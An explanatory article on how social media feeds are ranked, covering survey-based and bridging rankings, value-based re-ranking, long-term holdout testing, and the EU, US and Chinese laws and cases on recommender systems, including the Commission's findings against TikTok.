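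Facebook asks some viewers of Reels, its short videos, to rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests. According to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), engineers turn each rating into a yes or a no. They train a small model to predict that yes or no from the main ranker's predictions, such as the chance of a like, and from other facts about the viewer and the video. The model also estimates answers for people who have never seen the survey, based on how others answered in similar cases.

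Errors can enter at each step. People who answer surveys may differ from those who ignore them, and Meta can correct only for differences it can measure. The largest error probably comes from using the answers to predict what everyone else would say. When Meta's model predicted that a video matched a viewer's interests, the viewer agreed 63.2% of the time, up from 48.3% with the company's earlier method, so more than a third of these predictions were still wrong. The model also relies on predictions of engagement, so it may repeat some of their errors.

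One platform at the workshop reported a correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. Its predictions therefore account for about 4% of the variation in answers, and a single prediction is little better than a guess. But weak predictions can still improve a feed when a service makes billions of them. If predictions and answers both follow bell-shaped distributions, showing only the tenth of videos with the highest predicted answers would raise the average answer by about 0.35 standard deviations.

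In a test with more than 10 million Facebook users, the survey model increased high ratings by 5.4%, reduced low ratings by 6.84% and raised total engagement by 5.2%. Meta gives no margins of error, and it judged the model partly by the same survey used to train it, which favours the model. But the results suggest that a company can ask people what interests them without losing engagement.

The wording of a survey question also affects the answers. Workshop participants had found large differences between asking whether people like a post and asking whether it is good for the world. Because most people choose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, YouTube has offered answers that range from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

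In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked users of a large video feed whether a video matched their interests, whether it was worth their time, and how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. Only the question about returning helped predict whether people came back the next day, raising accuracy from 78% to 83%.

The researchers, who work at Meta, then trained a model to predict answers to that question. They raised a video's score if the predicted chance of a positive answer was above 0.76, lowered it if the chance was below 0.38 and otherwise left it unchanged. In a 14-day test, "not interested" responses fell by 2.6% and sessions per user rose by 0.03%.

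Asking users how likely they are to return measures what the company wants at least as much as what the user wants. Someone who wishes they could stop watching might truthfully answer "very likely". Asking people whether a video was worth their time comes closer to measuring what they want on reflection, but a company that cares mainly about return visits has less reason to ask this.

### Waiting months for the result

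Companies usually test a ranking change for one or two weeks before launching it. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, tested a new way of choosing between lists of videos for seven days, according to *SWIM* (2026). Time on the app rose by 0.351% and a measure of seven-day retention by 0.048%. Users already averaged more than two hours a day on the app, and a week is too short to show whether they would later regret the extra time.

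In a long-term holdout test, the company launches a change but keeps a random group of users on the old version for months, then compares them with everyone else. Cunningham and colleagues describe two cases in which the early result later reversed.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube lowered the scores of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in the holdout group after three months |
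| Facebook removed some quality terms from a random group's ranking | Most measures of activity up after one month | Overall activity down after two years |

In both cases, a two-week test would probably have favoured the feed with more low-quality material. A longer test can therefore benefit the company as well as its users. *Ranking by Engagement* (2023) argues that platforms' leaders care most about long-run retention and would give up a lot of engagement to get it.

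But people can return to a platform out of habit, so retention alone doesn't show that a ranking change made them better off. When Facebook tested its "meaningful social interactions" ranking, a survey of 100,000 people after six months found no difference in general wellbeing between users with the new ranking and the holdout group. In a separate holdout comparison, 0.5% more people reported the highest level of satisfaction.

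Cunningham and colleagues conclude that ranking changes typically move broad outcomes such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations (SD) over one to six months. To detect an effect of 0.01 SD reliably, a company would need roughly 157,000 survey answers each from users with the ranking change and users without it. Comparing these groups also doesn't capture changes in what creators post, since those changes reach both groups.

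The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), a report by a group of academics, campaigners and former industry staff, recommends that platforms continuously run holdout experiments lasting at least 12 months, publish the combined results and let independent auditors check them. Even Pinterest's two-month test of saved Pins was shorter than this.

### Adding variety

A diversity term lowers the score of an item that resembles those just shown:

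Adjusted score = score − penalty × similarity to recent items

Suppose two baking videos score 0.90 and 0.85, and a video about trains scores 0.70. Without a penalty for similarity, the baking videos come first and second. If the penalty is 0.3 and the baking videos have a similarity of 1, the second one's score drops to 0.55 after the first is placed, so the train video comes second. X's rule against showing too many posts by one author works similarly.

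There is little public evidence on what diversity terms do for users. Experiments with chronological feeds don't isolate their effect because, according to Cunningham and colleagues, companies often keep some diversity rules in those feeds too. A term that covers only the last few items spaces out similar videos but doesn't necessarily reduce their number. Someone who lingers on sad videos might see them alternate with football clips, with sad videos still filling half the feed. To limit the total, the service would have to track what it had shown over days or weeks.

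### Favouring posts that both sides like

Bridging-based ranking favours items that appeal to people who usually disagree. Aviv Ovadya and Luke Thorburn set out the idea in *Bridging Systems* (2023). A simple version ranks each item by its approval in the group that likes it least. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes this as max-min agreement. The table shows how this version would work for three invented posts and two political groups of equal size.

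| Post | Approval on the left | Approval on the right | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the right | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Attack on the left | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Plan to shorten hospital waits | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

Ranking by average approval puts the hospital post last, while bridging puts it first. A feed personalised for someone on the left would probably start with the post attacking the right.

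The best-known use of bridging is Community Notes on X, originally called Birdwatch, in which users write notes that add context to posts. Roughly speaking, X shows a note publicly only if people on both sides of politics rate it as helpful. The software works out the main divisions between users from how they rate notes, so it doesn't need to know anyone's party. In *Birdwatch* (2022), a survey showed that people with different political affiliations found notes selected by bridging more helpful than notes selected without it. That is encouraging, but people want more from a feed than helpful corrections.

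Bridging also gives each side something like a veto. An accurate report of a scandal may rank low because one party's supporters dislike it. And if the formula counts only two large groups, a post gets no credit for mattering a great deal to a small minority.

### Results of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge

In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Stray and colleagues tested bridging and related ideas on real feeds. They used five rankings, three chosen through a competition and two of their own. Together, the rankings slightly reduced hostility between supporters of the two American parties. The researchers also measured how the rankings affected people's use and experience of each site.

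On average, people spent 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. The paper's title refers to less polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement", which fits the result on X better than the other two. Still, the losses were small, and the gain on X suggests that a company's existing ranking may not be the best even for its own business.

Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the sites (by 0.038 SD) when asked questions such as whether they had learned something useful or seen something that affected them negatively. Their general wellbeing did not change detectably. So this is evidence of a small benefit to political life and a slightly worse experience for the people using the feeds.

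The effect on users' reported experience varied among the five rankings. One added posts from 95 news organisations chosen for reliability and political variety. It reduced hostility by 0.044 SD but worsened reported experience by 0.068 SD. Another promoted posts showing qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and demoted insults and moral outrage. It reduced hostility by almost as much, 0.042 SD, without a significant decline in experience. The same ranking without the demotion had no significant effect on hostility, though the study was too small to show that the two versions differed.

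The ranking closest to the worked example, called Diverse Approval, replaced political posts with ones that both Republicans and Democrats were expected to find valuable. It had no significant effect on hostility, and people who had it spent less time on X. But the researchers used a language model to predict how the average member of each party would rate each post, and they did not systematically check the predictions. This was a weak test of bridging, because a platform could use its own users' reactions instead.

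*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* argues that the effects would be larger if a platform adopted such rankings for everyone, on phones as well as computers. That is plausible but untested. Some of the research team are now building GreenEarth, a project that would let people on Bluesky, a smaller social network, use such feeds.

### Letting users choose the values

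Value-based re-ranking lets each user decide what the formula should reward. A language model reads every post and judges how strongly it expresses each of a list of values, and the user sets the weights:

Score = Σ (user's weight for a value × strength of that value in the post)

In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) built a browser extension that does this on X with 78 values drawn from psychology and research on online communities. The model's judgement of whether a value was present matched people's ratings 81.2% of the time. In an experiment with 257 people, those given the full list could express what they wanted more precisely than those given a shorter list from a single theory.

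*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to rank social media feeds by users' values, using 19 values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. The theory also describes how values conflict, as achievement does with caring. In two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, participants could tell a version of their own X feed ranked by their values from the usual one without being told which was which, though this became harder as they combined more values.

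These feeds were very different from people's normal feeds, with an average rank correlation of 0.06, where 0 means the orders are unrelated. By contrast, when Li and Gao tried new engagement weights on X's 2023 ranker, the order usually stayed almost the same. Changing what the formula counts can evidently matter much more than reweighting each kind of engagement.

Neither study shows that people were better off after weeks with this kind of feed, or that they would keep using it. The weights are also stated preferences, so they may reflect what people admire more than what they enjoy. They may also be partisan, as they were in the Twitter audit.

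### Who decides what is better?

Some of these proposals could be called paternalistic. A company that demotes angry posts overrides what people click on because it thinks something else would be better for them. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge went further and tried to change how people felt about their political opponents, though most people don't open Facebook for that purpose. Its participants had consented to a study, but a platform that made the same change for everyone might not ask for its users' consent.

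Jahanbakhsh and colleagues reply that engagement ranking isn't neutral either, because it favours short-term, individual values such as enjoyment and novelty. X also made a choice when it cut the weight on replies. This is a good argument that a feed can't avoid choosing values, but it doesn't justify any particular choice. Clicks at least come from users, whereas a company may decide for itself which posts are constructive. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that their own method could be used by platforms or governments to impose values on people.

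Surveys and bridging partly avoid this problem by relying on users' judgements. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) argues that bridging can select corrections to misinformation without a platform or government overtly choosing them. But someone still chooses the survey question or decides whose disagreement counts in bridging. Cunningham and colleagues note that a company can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a controversial demotion. According to former Facebook employees, the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

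Letting users set the values themselves is the most direct answer to the charge, but few people would do it. On most platforms represented at the workshop, at most a few percent of users used any ranking control other than following accounts. Defaults have far more influence. When Meta let people choose to hide like counts, 0.72% did so, but when it hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden.

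The Knight-Georgetown Institute therefore makes recommendations about defaults as well as choices. It wants platforms to offer several recommenders, with at least one designed for users' long-term value, and to make that kind the default for minors. If a platform doesn't know enough about what serves minors in the long term, the institute says their default should be unpersonalised. For countries outside the United States, where the law may allow more, it recommends a long-term default for adults too.

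The institute defines long-term value as what people want when they think ahead, but it lets each platform decide how to measure that. A company could choose return visits as its measure and change little. The institute also wants platforms to publish their ranking weights, their measures of long-term value and the targets they use to judge their product teams. Publishing these would make such a choice easier to spot.

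## What do laws and courts require of recommenders?

The European Union already requires platforms to disclose some of what the Knight-Georgetown Institute wants them to publish. Article 27 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied to most online platforms since 2024. Under it, a service that recommends posts or videos must explain in plain language the main factors that decide what people see, which of them matter most, and why. It must also describe any options users have for changing those factors.

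Platforms don't have to publish their weights, so these explanations can be vague. For example, X could have given users the same explanation, that replies count for more than likes, before and after it cut the weight on replies.

The Digital Services Act places heavier duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. Under Article 34, they must assess at least once a year how their service, including its recommender, could cause serious harm to minors, public health, elections or people's wellbeing. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. Under Article 38, they must offer at least one version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling, which roughly means using software to assess or predict someone's interests or behaviour from their personal data.

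Companies can still make the personalised version the default. They also choose their own measures for reducing risks, so a regulator that objects has to show that those measures are inadequate. The European Commission, which enforces these duties, is now trying to show this about TikTok's measures.

### The case against TikTok

In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender, broke the Digital Services Act (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). The Commission said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. It considered the screen-time tools too easy to dismiss and the parental controls too demanding of parents' time and skill.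 It wants TikTok to gradually disable features such as infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and adapt the recommender.

TikTok denied the February findings, called them meritless and said it would challenge them.

In the February case, the Commission treated the recommender as one of several features that keep people scrolling. In November, it turned to what the recommender selects and preliminarily found that TikTok had failed to assess and reduce the risk of rabbit holes in its "For You" feed. Officials called this the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*).

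Investigators chose to study videos that were legal and broke no TikTok rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. The Commission argues that such videos may be harmless individually but can damage people's mental health when a feed keeps showing them. On this view, a feed can be a rabbit hole even if its videos don't become more extreme.

The Commission obtained internal TikTok documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. It is keeping its testing methods secret so that platforms can't adapt to them, but this also means outsiders can't judge how good the tests were. TikTok can examine and contest the evidence. Independent audits with test accounts support some of the Commission's claims, though they don't show how often real users are affected.

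TikTok's main protection against repetition, which it calls dispersion, is designed to avoid recommending a series of similar videos on themes that are acceptable individually but could become a problem if watched repeatedly. According to Martin, the Commission considers this ineffective. The Commission also found that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that pressing "not interested" stops working after a while.

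*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines the evidence in TikTok's own risk assessment for 2025. TikTok rated the risk to users' wellbeing as medium-high before its protective measures and medium after them. It supported the lower rating partly with the number of videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. As Isola points out, these removal figures don't show whether users still get repeated videos on the same theme. Dispersion, which is meant to limit that repetition, applies to videos that TikTok leaves up.

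If TikTok removed twice as many self-harm videos, its removal figures would suggest better protection, even if an unhappy teenager still got 40 legal videos about sadness a day. To test whether dispersion reduces this repetition, TikTok could randomly switch it off for some users and compare how many videos on the same sensitive theme each group sees in a week. TikTok's report doesn't specify how much repetition the company tolerates.

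TikTok appears to have had a suitable comparison group. Martin describes an internal review, first reported by Bloomberg, which found that the company had withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects from about 10% of its users. One of those users was a 16-year-old American who died by suicide in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. The case illustrates an ethical problem with the long holdout tests that researchers recommend, because testing whether a protection works this way means withholding it from some people. It doesn't show that the changes would have prevented his death.

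In July, the Commission made a third preliminary finding against TikTok, about protecting minors. None of the three is a final decision. If the Commission confirms a violation, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

### Off switch or off by default?

On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed a consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act (DFA). It would cover any business that targets consumers in the EU, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*. The DSA's platform rules cover only services that distribute what their users upload, which leaves out Netflix's own catalogue.

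Article 17 of the proposal would require companies to let people switch off features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, including autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and rewards for using a service many days in a row. The duty would apply to features designed to encourage compulsive use and to those that a company could reasonably foresee would encourage it, so regulators would not always have to prove what the designers intended.

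*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) explains that the proposal also treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". EU consumer law uses that term for choices such as whether to buy something. Applying it to scrolling makes sense because a free service can profit from an extra hour of someone's attention without selling them anything.

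The Commission considered requiring companies to switch such features off by default for everyone, but rejected the idea partly because it could disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that this decision leaves people to protect themselves from features that companies deliberately test and profit from. Domínguez de Olazábal compares the likely result to cookie banners, which have made people impatient with privacy law itself.

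Domínguez de Olazábal also cites the Commission's consultation, in which 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred that people opt in to such features. Those respondents already wanted regulation, so the figure doesn't show what most consumers want. A better argument for changing the defaults is that very few people use the tools companies already offer. But someone who likes autoplaying music while cooking might reasonably object to having to switch autoplay on in every app.

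The proposed EU KIDS Act, which the Commission published on 17 September 2026, takes the stricter approach for people under 18. Galissaire explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (2026) that it would turn parts of the Commission's existing guidelines on protecting minors into binding rules. Social media and video services could not use designs that are intended or likely to encourage compulsive use by minors. The proposal's examples include endless feeds without meaningful breaks, notifications that draw minors back and benefits that users lose if they stay away.

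Article 10 would change the recommender itself. According to Rijo (2026), in *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts*, services would have to:

- give the most weight to preferences that a minor has explicitly stated
- switch off recommendations based on implicit signals by default
- stop using personal data from outside the service for minors' recommendations
- avoid recommending content that puts minors at risk, including through repetition
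- evaluate the recommender with measures of quality, safety and mental health.

The 2025 guidelines already favoured explicit signals. According to 5Rights Foundation's *Analysis of the Guidelines to Article 28.1 of the Digital Services Act* (2025), they advise platforms to use implicit signals only when this is in the child's best interests. The KIDS Act would make the restriction on implicit signals binding.

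If a 16-year-old girl asked for football videos and then lingered on videos about dieting, the default feed would favour football and ignore the lingering. This could stop a passing worry from filling her feed with dieting videos. But people state few preferences, so the service would have much less information about what she likes. It might have to fall back on generally popular videos, some of which could also be about dieting.

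The KIDS Act would also bar most large social media and video services from letting children under 15 open accounts themselves. Parents could set up a limited account for a 13- or 14-year-old, with a maximum of one hour a day. Children under 13 could use only certain video services made for them, through a parent's account. Companies would have six months after the law began to apply to disable existing accounts held by children under 15 or by people whose ages they could not establish.

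The proposal would require age checks on a large scale. Schmon (2026), in *EU Kids Act Won't Keep the Internet Accountable and Trustworthy*, objects on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that it would expand intrusive age verification and undermine everyone's privacy. The recommender rules would also affect adults, because services would have to apply the protections to all users except those they had established were over 18. An adult who refused an age check might therefore get the same kind of feed as a teenager, which some adults might prefer.

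Neither proposal is law. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on both, and could change them. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) says the DFA would apply 12 months after entering into force, which it calls a short time to redesign so many websites and apps.

### Verdicts and settlements in the United States

American plaintiffs have mostly challenged the design of social media rather than particular posts, partly because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, generally protects online services from liability for what their users publish.

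In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and YouTube in a case brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted to their services as a child and that this had damaged her mental health. Her case was about the services' design as a whole, including autoplay and endless scrolling, so the verdict doesn't show what the jurors would have decided about personalised ranking alone. It also settles only her claim and sets no rule for ranking posts. But many other people have sued, so companies may decide that changing their feeds is cheaper than fighting the lawsuits.

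A court in New Mexico has ordered Meta to pay $567 million in the state's case over harm to children. A payment does not itself change a company's algorithm, but a large enough one gives the company a reason to reconsider it.

Settlements can be more specific about design. In August 2026, Meta agreed to child-safety rules that include the proposed two-hour daily limit for under-18s. In *Meta’s Agreed Child Safety Rules and How Congress Makes Them Law*, Stonelake (2026) argues that the agreement proves such rules are feasible, but that they would not survive constitutional review if a law imposed them broadly. Stonelake is a former Meta employee who has sued the company, and so is not a neutral observer. Still, a company can agree in a settlement to limits that a government may have no power to impose.

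### Is a personalised feed free speech?

California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976) regulates personalisation directly. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its main requirements. A platform may not give minors a feed built from their past behaviour without verifiable parental consent. By default, it must switch personalisation off for minors and limit their feed to one hour a day. By 2027, it must also assess whether each user is a minor.

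Meta, TikTok and YouTube asked a federal court for a preliminary injunction to block key parts of the law while their case continued. They argued that choosing what to show users is speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. On 5 August 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused because he thought they were unlikely to win. His ruling was not a final judgment on the law.

Davila wrote that a personalised feed is "merely a mirror" of users' own perceived interests. He reasoned that a platform expresses a view about what people should see when it bans posts about self-harm, but not when it shows someone cat videos because software predicts that the person will watch them.

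The companies relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said that the Constitution protects platforms' choices about moderating and arranging other people's posts. A newspaper editor who decides which articles go on the front page is exercising free speech, even if other people wrote them. A platform could argue that it makes the same kind of choice when it selects posts for its feed, and that its decisions are still its own when software carries them out.

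In *Moody*, however, the Supreme Court expressly left open how to treat feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Davila's comparison with a mirror fits such a feed well, but it fits real feeds less well because engineers decide how much a share should count compared with a like, and companies add rules about variety, quality and whose posts to favour. X's decision to boost posts from people who follow each other didn't reflect any one user's interests, and TikTok's dispersion software is meant to stop the feed from mirroring people too closely.

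If courts protect feeds according to how much judgement the company exercises, a feed ranked only for engagement might get the least protection. A company that demotes angry posts or adds reliable news would have a better claim that its feed is a form of expression. This could encourage companies to exercise more judgement, or to add a few editorial rules mainly to strengthen their legal position.

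Parental consent rules and age checks also affect users' rights. A teenager who has no local friends interested in astronomy, or who is looking for support they can't get at home, may depend on a personalised feed to find people and information. Requiring a parent's consent could cut off the teenagers who most need privacy from their parents. Age checks may discourage adults who want to read lawful material anonymously.

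California can reply that SB 976 doesn't ban any post or viewpoint. Teenagers can still search for astronomy videos and follow astronomers, and companies can still publish the same material. The law limits how a platform uses a minor's past behaviour to choose what to show next. That makes it easier to defend than a law against particular opinions, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because a right to publish is worth less if the government can decide how people find what is published.

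In September 2026, California banned personalised recommendation feeds and autoplay for people under 16 as part of a package of 13 bills, according to Stanciuc's *California has banned personalised feeds for under-16s* (2026).

### China's right to switch recommendations off

China has regulated recommendation algorithms directly since 1 March 2022, before the EU's rules took effect. Its rules cover websites and apps that use algorithms to select what people see, including short-video apps, online shops and news services. Under Article 17, a service must offer either a version that doesn't target users' personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch algorithmic recommendations off. If someone switches them off, the service must stop them immediately. It must also let users select or delete the labels about them that it uses for recommendations.

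China's right to opt out of personalised recommendations resembles Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), and in both cases the personalised feed can remain the default. The EU's rule covers only very large platforms and search engines, while China's applies regardless of size. China's rules also prohibit algorithms that lead people to become addicted or spend excessively, and require companies to explain the basic principles of their recommenders.

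The largest difference is that the Chinese state requires services to promote material it approves of. Recommenders must uphold "mainstream values" and spread "positive energy", the government's phrases for such material, and companies must show it in prominent places, such as home pages and lists of popular searches. Users in China can turn off feeds based on their own behaviour, but the government still influences what everyone sees. Services that can influence public opinion must also register details of their algorithms with the authorities.

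### Content, design, data and defaults

The laws differ in whether they regulate what a feed contains, how it works, what information it uses or which settings people start with. The table shows what each would mean for a 15-year-old.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it mainly regulates | Default feed for a 15-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | In force | Disclosure, risks and choice | Personalised, with a duty to protect minors |
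| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposed | Design | Compulsive features on, with an off switch |
| EU KIDS Act | Proposed | Design, data and defaults | No recommendations from implicit signals |
| California's SB 976 | Judge refused to block it | Data and defaults | Not personalised, one hour a day |
| California's under-16 ban | Passed in September 2026 | Data and design | Not personalised, no autoplay |
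| China's rules | In force since 2022 | Content, design and choice | Personalised, with an off switch |

European lawmakers have a constitutional reason to avoid regulating content. Dreyer explains in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* that member states have traditionally decided whether particular material suits children, because the judgment depends on national culture. Rules about notifications, default settings and recommenders apply regardless of a video's content, so the Commission can justify them as rules for the EU's single market.

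The separation is less clear in the TikTok case. Officials stressed that they were not asking the company to remove anything, but to limit repeated videos about sadness, TikTok must decide which videos qualify. Its software might wrongly include a video about recovering from depression and show it less often to people it would have helped. Ignoring watch time, as the KIDS Act would require by default for minors, avoids this problem because the software can treat all subjects alike.

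Under design rules that require regular breaks and ban autoplay, a feed could still fill with dieting videos. Restrictions on the data a service can use address that problem more directly, but they also remove some of what people value in personalisation. A service that doesn't use how long a teenager lingers on each video will be slower to detect a new interest in jazz as well as a new interest in losing weight.

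Defaults can have large effects without removing anyone's choice, as they did when Meta hid like counts. California's SB 976 and the KIDS Act both rely on defaults, though under SB 976 a parent has to approve any change to them.

The rules also differ in how easily a regulator can check them. Anyone can open an app and see whether autoplay is on. An auditor checking whether a recommender ignores watch time would need test accounts like those in Jamie and colleagues' study, some of which lingered on mental-health videos while others skipped them. If the KIDS Act's default worked as intended, accounts registered to minors should get about the same share of such videos whether they linger or skip.
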